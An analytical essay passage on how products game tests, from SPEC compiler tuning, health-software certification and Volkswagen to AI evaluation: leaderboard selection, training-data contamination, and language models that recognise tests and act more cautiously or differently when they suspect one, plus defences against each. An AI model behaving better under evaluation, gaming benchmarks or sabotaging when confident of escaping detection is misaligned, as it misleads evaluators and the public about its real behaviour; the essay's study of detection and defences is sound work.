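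The program is one of ten in its suite, and the total score is the geometric mean of all ten, so a 50 percent gain on one program raises the total by only about 4 percent (1.5 to the power of one-tenth is 1.04). ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* similarly estimates that Intel's results were a single-digit percentage too high.

ServeTheHome compared a server that used the older compiler with a newer one that had a slightly faster Intel processor and a compiler without the optimisation. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs and markedly slower on the tenth. Anyone could have made this comparison, because SPEC publishes the score for every program along with the compiler version. But ServeTheHome made it after SPEC had added the notes and Intel had removed the optimisation. SPEC does not explain in the notes how the problem was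 discovered.

The tuning may not have been meant to deceive. A reader commenting on ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) suggested that it happens naturally when developers test each new compiler version on the same programs and keep the changes that make those programs faster, whether or not other programs benefit. If so, a fixed test can gradually lose its value through ordinary development.

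SPEC has since tightened its rules. The rules for CPU 2017, last revised in SPEC (2020), required an optimisation to help programs outside the suite, though SPEC acknowledged that it was sometimes hard to tell which optimisations did. For CPU 2026, SPEC bans "benchmark specials" and describes how to identify them. An optimisation breaks the rule if, for example, a benchmark's name triggers it or it relies on information that could only have come from the benchmark. The optimisation's developer can defend it by showing a gain of more than 1.75 percent on an independent real program, based on the median of ten runs with the optimisation and ten without. If the evidence is mixed or inconclusive, SPEC uses a list of less exact criteria.

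This is a practical way to check whether an improvement carries over to other programs, but the threshold is low. An optimisation that speeds up the benchmark by 50 percent and one outside program by 2 percent would meet it. SPEC still has no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest.

### When gaming pays

A test is easiest to game when the maker knows it in advance. If the certifier had drawn 16 drugs at random on the day, software with only 16 codes would have had almost no chance of passing, and software that handled 80 percent of all the codes would have passed about 3 percent of the time (0.8 to the power of 16). A random draw is much worse at finding small gaps, since software that handled 99 percent of the codes would still have passed about 85 percent of the time.

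The size of the reward matters too, especially when it depends on a single verdict. Health software that lacked one required function could lose its certificate even if everything else worked well, and all its customers could then lose their payments. A shortcut for the last missing function was therefore worth as much as the whole certificate. NextGen went ahead with its test because, according to an internal message, a delay "would impact Sales". But companies also have a reason to game tests that have no pass mark, because a slightly higher SPEC score can help sell a server.

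Repeating a test helps little if the test stays the same. eClinicalWorks allegedly passed the same drug-code test twice, and Volkswagen's software got its cars through emissions tests for years.

Who chooses the product for testing also matters. NextGen could allegedly use a special add-on because the certifier saw only what the company brought. Buying the product in a shop would prevent that, but it would not have stopped Volkswagen, because every car contained software that could detect the test. Some language models can also detect when they are being tested.

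A product is less likely to pass a connectathon without meeting the requirement, although companies can read the test descriptions in advance. A maker of prescribing software would normally have to complete the test with three partners, and an engineer at any of them could ask for a drug that is not in the description. The partners have a reason to ask, because their own products will have to handle the same messages in hospitals.

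Companies also have less to gain from cheating at a connectathon. A company that lacks a function can leave out that profile or withdraw from it during the week, and IHE-Europe does not publish the failure. A company that passes appears in a public list, which may help its sales but does not directly bring its customers government money. NextGen's alleged method could still work, since a company could bring a special version on a laptop and the published results do not identify the version. If a government made payments depend on those results, more companies would have a reason to try it.

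### How the cases came to light

| Product | When it passed | What exposed it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks | July 2013 | A technician's lawsuit and the investigation that followed | From May 2015 |
| NextGen | Early 2013 | A lawsuit by two nurses and the investigation that followed | From November 2018 |
| Volkswagen | From the 2009 models | Road measurements by university researchers | Public in September 2015 |
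| Intel's compiler | Mostly 2022 and 2023 | A ruling by SPEC | Public in early 2024 |

The Justice Department's announcement about Greenway does not mention a whistleblower or explain how the investigation began.

In the cases where we know how the gaming was discovered, the official test did not expose it. The technician and the nurses knew the products from everyday work, and the university researchers measured the cars under conditions that the software had not been written to recognise. Users usually notice symptoms, such as a missing result on a screen, and may not know that the product was prepared for a test. In the health cases, investigators needed access to internal messages to connect the symptoms to that preparation.

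The whistleblowers also had a financial incentive, under a law that gives them a share of what the government recovers. Delaney received about 19 percent of the eClinicalWorks settlement, and the two nurses received 18 percent of NextGen's. The law covers only false claims for government money, so it offers no reward to an engineer who discovers that a company tuned a product to a benchmark in order to advertise the result.

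These cases don't show how common gaming is. By 2023, the federal prosecutor's office in Vermont had resolved five investigations into misconduct by health records companies, but that number includes only the companies it caught. Any product that passed in the same way but was never the subject of a lawsuit or independently measured still counts as a pass.

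## Gaming in AI evaluation and the defences that carry over

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise a particular test. An AI model can earn a misleading score without anything so deliberate. A developer may tune a model to a test, or submit many versions and publish only the best result. Test questions may get into a model's training data by accident, which researchers call contamination. Or the model may recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. Each problem needs its own remedy, because a rule that fixes one, such as requiring developers to publish every attempt, may not fix another, such as leaked questions.

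### The best of many private attempts

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. In early 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories.

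Picking the highest score exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is the version's true level plus some random error that depends on which people voted. The highest score is usually one that this error raised. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions will on average score above its true level by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error.

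Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals, about 21 points either way, imply that the random error in each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena, which runs the site, points out that the two intervals overlap. A 17-point gap is indeed unremarkable, since the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 15 points. But this chance variation lets a company gain by submitting many versions.

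| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Excess if the error is 11 points | Excess if the error is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

The error shrinks as votes accumulate. LMArena calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to an error of about 5 points. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. The objection to the size of the gain is sound, but LMArena's own calculation also shows a gain.

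LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new visitors vote. How quickly this happens depends on whether the old votes still count. If a version was selected based on 3,000 votes and the site pools them with later ones, another 3,000 votes halve the bias, but it takes 27,000 new votes to reduce it to a tenth. Counting only the new votes would remove it at once. LMArena planned to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the company had privately tested more than ten models in parallel.

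In practice the versions also differ in quality. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. LMArena thinks helping a developer find its best version is good, which is fair if users then get that version. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users could get.

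A developer can also train on the questions that arena visitors ask. Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in one model's training from zero to 70 percent, and its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a model, so the experiment doesn't prove that the arena score would rise as much. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that their own model appeared in fewer contests than its commercial rivals.

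### Test questions in the training data

OpenAI found leaked answers as well as broken tasks when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real programs. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the task's text, for at least some tasks. The repairs come from public programs, and many developers train on public code, so answers can leak into training data without anyone intending it.

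GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only" that the instructions did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which release of the program had introduced the option.

A benchmark can lose its value even if no question leaks. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 paper on language-model benchmarks that shares its title with Berjon's essay on browser testing, explains that developers keep the training methods that do well on a popular benchmark. Over time, those methods come to suit that benchmark in particular. Compilers may have come to suit the SPEC programs in the same way, because engineers tested each new compiler on them.

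*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much exposure to a test can raise a model's score. A small model trained on ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5 percent for the same model after a similar amount of clean training. The 10.8-point gain is large, but three full copies are also a lot of exposure.

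*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) isolated the effect more carefully. The experiment used 2,048 families of new programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an invented fact that a model could not work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, gave each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the two on every task. Seeing the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing. The gain was almost as large on reworded tasks and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points on tasks with a changed structure.

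Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, asked whether contamination also changes which model comes first. They ranked 47 public models on the original questions from four well-known benchmarks and again on paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A model that other researchers had deliberately trained on the answers to one benchmark fell 17 places when the paraphrases replaced the original questions, which shows that the method can detect a leak. Among the public models, the median advantage on the original wording was zero, and the largest was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

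A zero can mean that a model never saw the questions, or that what it learned from them also helped with the paraphrases, as in the LeakScale experiment. Xiao and Cheng's second comparison, which used newly written questions and gave a correlation of 0.972, is therefore stronger evidence. Some of the drop probably comes from using different questions. The ranking seems fairly reliable for these models, but they belong to older families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and newer models may differ more in what they have seen. A stable ranking also doesn't help an evaluator who needs to know whether a model has reached a dangerous level of skill, because contamination that adds five points to every model's score makes every score too high without changing the order.

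### Comparing public questions with fresh ones

An evaluator can estimate the inflation by writing new questions that match the public ones in subject and difficulty. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of 500 public questions correctly and 70 percent of 500 fresh ones. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.027

The gap is therefore 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.7 and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 15 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the fresh questions may be harder. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing one benchmark, HellaSwag, lowered the scores of even uncontaminated models by about 21 points, because the new wording made the questions more difficult.

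An older model, trained before the public questions appeared, can again help separate difficulty from contamination. If it scores 62 percent on the public set and 57 percent on the fresh one, about half of the 10-point gap is probably due to difficulty. The remaining 5 points have a standard error of about 4.1 if the two models' errors are independent, so the evidence of contamination is now weak. Pairing each fresh question with a similar public one and comparing results pair by pair would usually make the estimate more precise.

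An evaluator needs many questions to detect a small leak. If a model scores 80 percent on one set and 77 percent on the other, each set needs about 1,500 questions for the gap to be twice its standard error. The smallest effect in the LeakScale experiment was about three percentage points.

### Models that recognise a test

Leading models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked twelve models to estimate the probability that each transcript in a set came from a test, and all the leading models did much better than chance. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. This means that, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, they would assign the test the higher probability about 80 percent of the time. The models were asked to make this judgement, so the results don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted,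 or whether it then acts differently.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests how safely models control robots, offers some evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. It examined their visible reasoning in hazardous tasks for such suspicion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. The two other open-weight models showed a difference in the same direction. If suspicion caused the difference, and a model with DeepSeek's rates suspected a test in half of its episodes, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour would be 31.5 percent, compared with 39 percent in use where it suspected no test.

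But the comparison doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more careful, since a more obvious hazard might cause both. Suspicion doesn't always lead to caution either. In one episode, the model reasoned that the scene was probably a simulated test in which it ought to refuse, guessed that it was expected to pour a liquid anyway, and poured it. OpenAI describes a similar confusion in training, where a model may correctly conclude that it is in a safety test but wrongly assume that the test rewards obedience. In some cases, the reasoning was so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

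Counting models' remarks about tests gives only a lower limit on how often they recognise one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The count can also change for unrelated reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30 percent more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently, and less to any large change in how it reasoned about tests.

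The problem already limits what evaluators will conclude. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be weighed alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

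### Which older defences help

The simplest defence is to draw new test inputs from a large set of possibilities, as the certifier could have done with the drug codes. An AI evaluator can generate new numbers, names and files for each task after the developer has frozen the model. This helps against contamination and tuning to particular questions. A developer can still train on the pattern behind the questions, which is harmless only if the pattern covers the whole skill. Difficulty also varies between draws, so an evaluator who wants to compare models should give them all the same inputs. New inputs do not stop a model from recognising a test.

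MLPerf, the benchmark of computer speed, uses compliance runs. After the normal run, the company entering a computer adds a settings file to the test software and runs it again under changed conditions. One compliance run checks that the computer's answers at full speed are as accurate as those in a separate accuracy run. Another checks whether the computer is reusing stored answers instead of calculating them afresh. A script checks the result, and under MLPerf's instructions an entry without the logs is not valid. The extra work is small. The *Submission Guidelines* from MLCommons, the group behind the benchmark, specify two or three additional runs in the main division, each at least ten minutes long for each way of feeding in the data.

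The companies do these runs themselves, so MLPerf also audits entries. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* lets the auditor examine anything that looks suspicious, beyond the listed steps. The submission rules also require source code, so that others can repeat the run. An AI evaluator could similarly ask a developer to repeat part of a reported test with new random choices and a different order of questions, and to hand over the logs. This would expose a special set-up or a lucky run. It would do little about contamination or test recognition, because a model that has memorised an answer will repeat it, and a model that recognises the first run as a test will probably recognise the second.

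Internet engineers found a way to catch products that rely on a fixed list of options. Some servers using the encryption protocol TLS dropped the connection when a browser offered an option they didn't know, and nobody noticed until engineers added a new one. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves a set of meaningless values that browsers can include at random. A correct server ignores them, but a faulty one fails straight away, while it has few users and its maker can still fix it easily. The name comes from an earlier draft, *Applying GREASE to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2019), which compares an unused part of the protocol to a joint that eventually rusts and seizes up.

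The equivalent in an AI test is to vary details that should not matter. If a public test of customer service agents always calls the refund tool "issue_refund", an evaluator can rename it in half of the runs, shuffle the list of tools and add one that the task doesn't need. An agent whose pass rate drops from 80 to 50 percent after the renaming was relying partly on the test's wording. This method exposes narrow tuning and some contamination, but the gains in the LeakScale experiment survived rewording, so a steady score doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. GREASE also catches careless makers better than dishonest ones, since the reserved values are public and a maker could program its product to accept them. In an AI test, odd names and useless tools may also make the scenario less realistic and the test easier to recognise.

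Hidden tests protect against contamination only while they stay hidden. After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI called for more privately written benchmarks, such as its own GDPval, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the work. *Measuring What Matters* recommends keeping back part of every benchmark for the same reason. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find broken tasks, and a hosted model's provider receives the questions as soon as someone tests the model. Even without seeing the questions, a developer that submits 27 versions to a hidden test and sees all 27 scores learns which one scores best, so the evaluator also has to limit the number of attempts.

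At a connectathon, a product has to work with several independent partners. AI evaluators could copy this by having several institutes write separate tests of the same ability. Tuning a model to one institute's tasks would then help less with the others', and a score far above the rest would suggest tuning or contamination. The institutes need different source material, because tests based on the same public programs may share the same leaks. Separate tests help only slightly with models that recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves worse in a more realistic test, the difference is a useful warning, but a model may recognise all the tests.

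Publishing every attempt directly counters the selective reporting of good scores. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and suggest a limit of about three versions in testing at a time. A reader who knows that a score was the best of ten can allow for it being inflated by up to about 1.5 standard deviations. LMArena, by contrast, publishes results only for models that the public can use, much as IHE-Europe publishes only the successes at its connectathons. Even an evaluator that discloses everything can list only the attempts it saw, and a developer can run a public benchmark privately any number of times before submitting a model.

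| Defence | Tuning and selection | Contamination | Recognising the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs from a large space | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Compliance runs and audits | Partly | Hardly | No |
| Random variation, as in GREASE | Partly | Partly | No, and may make it easier |
| Hidden tests | Partly, if attempts are limited | Mostly, until the questions leak | No |
| Several independent evaluators | Partly | Partly | Slightly |
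| Publishing every attempt | Selection only | No | No |

The last column is almost empty because these methods change the questions or the reporting, and a model can recognise even a new, secret question as part of a test.

### Why the Volkswagen case helps only partly

Volkswagen's software is the closest precedent for a product that behaves better under test, but engineers wrote it deliberately, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. A language model can learn to behave this way in training without anyone intending it, and there is no separate piece of software to find and remove. The car's software also had a single purpose, whereas a model that detects signs of a test may act more cautiously, follow instructions more closely or behave no differently.

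The road measurements that exposed Volkswagen are also hard to copy in AI evaluation. An evaluator testing whether a model would sabotage safety research has to create an opportunity for sabotage, and that situation may look unusual to the model however well the evaluator stages it.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. The team tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which acted as research assistants inside an AI company. To make the setting realistic, they copied the tools and standing instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then ran ordinary tasks from their colleagues' use of Claude Code in the simulated setting and asked the models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. Most did worse than chance, and the best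 was right 62 percent of the time.

But the models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, often because the situation was more sensitive than everyday work. In those scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1 percent of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 36.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the institute could not see its full reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that it did not suspect a test.

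The team found no sabotage by any of the models. They accept that their tests could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of escaping detection. The real sessions also came from one organisation's staff and one model, so the near-chance result may not hold for other kinds of work.

Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be useful when its task makes the model suspicious. If the model would find the same request just as suspicious in real use, its behaviour in the test still predicts its behaviour there. This is reasonable, but it requires the real situation to look as much like a test as the simulated one does, and nobody can check that for events that have not yet happened.

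Other teams start from real conversations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes one method that replays a real session with an agent and adds a test request at the end. Another method removes personal details from users' conversations and has a new model write the next reply. With the second method, models suspected a test about as rarely as they do in ordinary use. Outside evaluators are at a disadvantage because the developer usually holds the conversations. Ordinary conversations also seldom contain the dangerous situations that evaluators most want to examine. For those, some evaluators use a realism filter, in which a model scores each step of a simulated scene and triggers a rewrite if the step looks artificial.

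Models also differ in which signs of a test they respond to. *EvalDetectBench* found that, on GDPval's professional tasks, GPT-5.4 more often judged a transcript by the work itself, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more weight to explicit signs of a test. An evaluator therefore needs to check a test's realism separately for each model.

Researchers can also find a pattern in a model's internal activity that is associated with the idea of being tested, weaken it, and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. The unaltered model's results had therefore been somewhat too favourable, although weakening the pattern may have affected more than the model's awareness of the test.

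The technique of changing a model's internal activity is still unreliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produced a particular marker, which could be counted, more often when a situation looked like a test. Telling the model in its instructions that it was not being evaluated brought the marker close to zero, and changing its internal activity worked less well. Telling the model that it was in real use had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a model in real use can still be under evaluation. To change a model's internal activity, evaluators also need access to its weights, the numbers that training produces, and for most of the leading models they have to ask the developer.

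## What a pass says about performance in use

Even when nobody games a test and the product cannot detect that it is being tested, a pass may be weak evidence of how the product will work for customers. The test covers only a few partner products and tasks, in a well-prepared set-up, whereas customers use the product with whatever they already have.

### How much three partners can show

At an IHE connectathon, a company normally has to succeed with three partners. Suppose the organisers drew those three at random from a large market. If a product fails with a share *f* of all possible partners, the chance that it succeeds with all three is:

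(1 − *f*)³

The chance of passing all three tests falls to 5 percent when *f* is about 63 percent, so by the usual 95 percent standard, three passes cannot rule out a product that fails with nearly two-thirds of its potential partners.

| Random partners, all successful | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. A product that passes with three partners may well work with every other partner product, but three results are too few to show that. The limits are a little lower in a small market. If only ten partner products exist, three random passes rule out failure with six or more of them, but not with five.

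Connectathon partners are a self-selected sample, though. Their makers prepared for months and sent an engineer who could change a setting on the spot. In use, a hospital may need to exchange records with a ten-year-old system that nobody has updated.

Companies can also drop a failed attempt and try another partner, which makes passing easier. Suppose a product has a 50 percent chance of working with each partner, the results are independent, and nothing is repaired. It would pass 12.5 percent of the time if it had to work with all three assigned partners, but about 86 percent of the time if its maker could try eight partners and needed any three successes. Repairs made during the week, by contrast, improve the product, though customers benefit only if the fix reaches them.

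### Documents from certified health software

Certification has a similar weakness when the test covers only part of what customers need. From 2014, doctors and hospitals in a US payment programme had to use software that could produce patient summaries in a common format called C-CDA. Certifiers checked the structure of these documents with an official validator. In *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?* (2014), D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues examined whether another program could also rely on the documents' content.

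The researchers contacted 107 organisations and collected 91 sample documents from 21 software products, 17 of which had a certificate by the end of the study. They chose one document per product, usually the fullest, and two researchers inspected seven kinds of information in it, such as allergies and medicines. Although they counted a repeated problem only once for each kind of information in a document, they recorded 615 errors and variations, or about 29 per document.

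| Type of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional information that only some products included | 161 | No label showing whether a test result was normal |
| Wrong, outdated or missing codes | 142 | The code for penicillin beside the word "codeine" |
| Unsuitable or varying structure | 110 | A vaccine listed among the test results |
| Incorrect data | 97 | A dose of "40 mg" where the field needed the number of tablets |
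| The same fact written in different ways | 52 | "Every day" expressed in hours or in days |
| Faulty links to the written text | 45 | A cough recorded as an allergic reaction, with no link to aspirin as the cause |
| Other | 8 | |

The validator could not have found many of these. It reported no errors for ten of the 21 products and an average of 71 for the others. Most of the products with the highest counts had no certificate. D'Amore and colleagues also ran a second tool, written by Mandel, which checked the medical codes and units and scored each document against good practice. Scores averaged 63 percent and ranged from 23 to 100. The two tools' results were practically uncorrelated (R² below 0.01), so a clean result from the validator did not indicate whether a document used the right codes.

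The researchers had expected this, because the two tools check different things. But several companies told them that they had concentrated on passing the validator and paid less attention to what doctors needed from the data. The certification rules also let a product leave out a medicine's dose and timing, even when the doctor had entered them. Without the timing, a receiving program cannot remind a patient to take a tablet every eight hours.

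The figure of 615 combines breaches of the specification with differences that the specification allowed, such as 12 ways of writing a telephone number, and the study does not give separate totals. The companies volunteered or had already published their documents, and the patients were fictional. The study therefore shows that software could satisfy the validator and still produce documents that other programs would misread, but it did not measure how often this happened in hospitals, where D'Amore and colleagues expected to see more problems.

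SMART Health IT's later article, *C-CDAs*, went further and argued that no program could read all the structured data in a randomly selected document correctly and without ambiguity. The team says software companies had supported the earlier paper's findings at a government meeting. Their support is useful confirmation, but the study did not draw its documents at random, so it cannot support a claim about every document.

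### Evidence from doctors and network engineers

*EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians* provides evidence from actual use, based on a national survey of American family doctors. Across the types of data in the survey, fewer than a third often received information from outside organisations automatically in their record system. Many who did receive it said it was hard to find or use.

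Every doctor in the survey answered, so the result is not skewed by people with strong complaints being more likely to reply. The answers are still the doctors' own impressions, and they don't show which product was at fault, or whether any was. A doctor may receive nothing because a neighbouring hospital has not joined the network. The researchers point out that each doctor's experience depends on the systems at every other organisation that treats the same patients. A certificate for one product cannot cover all those systems. The researchers also found no group of doctors with consistently better experiences whose methods others could copy.

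Mobile networks have traditionally come as a package from one supplier. In the 5G Challenge, a pair of US government competitions in 2022 and 2023, contestants instead tried to join parts from several makers, using published specifications for the connections between them. *Test Plans, Results, and Lessons Learned About Open RAN Integration* (Pinson, 2025) reports that several companies succeeded in a limited time, without having planned or tried the combination beforehand.

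But they spent much of that time on settings and on mismatches where makers had chosen different options from the specification. Teams that shared information progressed significantly faster. Their success shows that engineers can connect the parts if they cooperate. A network operator also needs to know how long the work will take, and whether the suppliers will still be as helpful when no prize is at stake. A test report could provide part of this information by recording the hours between the first attempt and the first working connection, along with every setting the engineers changed.

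AI evaluators could record the same thing. A company that deploys a model with a quickly written prompt should not expect the score that the American team got with a more careful prompt in the institutes' 2024 pilot.

### The American duty to test in real use

US regulators later addressed the gap between certification and use with a requirement called "Real World Testing". Developers of certified health software had to test it in the kind of setting where their customers use it. They had to submit a plan to the certifier and later report the results. The results could reveal faults that a laboratory script would miss, but they were not independent evidence because the developers wrote the plans.

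The government began to relax this duty before it changed the rules. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, told developers that it did not expect them to submit test plans, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*. In December 2025, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed cuts to the plans, the results and the related rules on newer versions of standards. According to the law firm Reed Smith, developers would no longer submit plans, and they would report full results only for four requirements about APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from each other. For everything else, they would report only on their use of newer versions of standards.

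ONC released the final rule in October 2026. It dropped 14 of the programme's 60 certification requirements and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), and the government expects the changes to save $1.5 billion. ONC argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that developers will have more time for their customers' specific needs and that easier certification will bring more competition.

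Developers have to follow the final rule's section on real-world testing, not the proposal or the earlier summaries. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC kept most of the proposal's main aims but scaled the plan back significantly. Most of the final rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

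One change directly affects AI models in health software, such as those that predict which patients are likely to become seriously ill. Under the earlier rules, developers had to show doctors where such a model's training data came from and how it performed for different groups of patients. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule removes this duty and ends certification audits of how developers watch for drift, a change in a model's performance over time. Hospitals can still ask for this information in their contracts, but a certificate will no longer show that anyone has checked it.

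ONC and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid have started a voluntary programme to test electronic prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. Landi (2026) reports in *ONC, CMS move electronic prior authorization into real-world testing* that they want to see how the standards work in everyday practice before federal requirements take effect in 2027. Early testing lets companies fix faults before doctors depend on the system. But volunteers are probably better prepared than companies that don't take part, so a high success rate among them would not show that the whole industry is ready.

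### Why an AI score may not carry over

A developer of health software at least knows which messages its product must exchange. An AI model is a general tool, which one company may use to draft letters and another to approve refunds. Singapore AISI warns that a model that scores well on a public leaderboard may still fail once a company adds its own documents, filters and tools, or once a conversation runs over several turns. The institute regards such benchmarks as a starting point, with results that rarely translate directly to real use.

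The gap can come from the mix of tasks, the setting, the users or inconsistency between runs, and each cause needs a different remedy.

A model's overall success rate can differ between a test and actual use, even if its success rate on each type of task stays the same, because the mix of tasks can differ. If a model solves 90 percent of routine tasks and 50 percent of difficult ones, it will score 82 percent on a benchmark in which four-fifths of the tasks are routine. In an office where only two-fifths are routine, it will succeed 66 percent of the time. An evaluator who publishes a result for each type of task lets the office calculate the rate for its own mix. The types of task tested also have to match the work, so Singapore AISI recommends testing a medical documentation system on summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, not on multiple-choice questions.

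The setting includes everything the company has built around the model. A search program may retrieve the wrong document, or a filter may block a harmless answer. The evaluator can measure the effect by giving the same tasks to the model alone and to the complete system. If the model succeeds on 85 percent of them and the system on 70 percent, a better model may not help much. Singapore AISI suggests testing the components separately to find the fault. A system can also be accurate but too slow or expensive for the job, and a benchmark score does not measure speed or cost.

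Users can cause a large gap because a benchmark question normally contains all the facts that the model needs. Suppose a medical chatbot gives the right advice 95 percent of the time when it has the important facts, and never when it lacks them. If patients mention those facts in 60 percent of conversations and follow right advice 80 percent of the time, only about 46 percent of them do the right thing (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8). Perfect medical knowledge would raise that only to 48 percent. But if a newer chatbot asked better questions and obtained the facts in 90 percent of conversations, the result would be 68 percent, with the same benchmark score. A gap that researchers measured with an older model may therefore have narrowed, and they would have to repeat the study with users to find out.

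Inconsistency between runs can make a model harder for customers to rely on, even if its average success rate stays the same. Suppose two models each succeed in 90 percent of runs. The first always succeeds on 90 percent of its tasks and always fails on the rest, so a company can learn which tasks not to give it. The second has a 90 percent chance of success on every task. If the company runs each task ten times, the first model will complete 90 percent of the tasks without a failure, and the second only about 35 percent (0.9 to the power of 10). On many tasks in the institutes' cybersecurity exercise, the agents succeeded in some runs and failed in others, like the second model.

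To find out which cause matters most, an evaluator can move from the benchmark to real use one step at a time. The evaluator first replaces the public questions with tasks from the company's own records, then adds the complete system, then brings in real users, and repeats the runs at each step. If the success rate falls from 85 percent on the benchmark to 77, 71 and then 55 percent, the largest drop came when real users were added. The drops suggest where to look but don't measure each cause's effect precisely, because the causes can interact. For example, a confusing screen may matter only to people who are new to the work.

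### What an evaluator can claim

A pass supports a claim about the version, set-up and tasks that the evaluator tested. For the shop whose agent may refund orders up to 30 days old, a sound claim might be: "This version, with the shop's own tools and filters, correctly handled 285 of 300 requests drawn at random from last month's records." The success rate is 95 percent, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the agent also refused all 100 separate requests for refunds on older orders, the evaluator could add that the agent's failure rate on such requests is probably below 3 percent.

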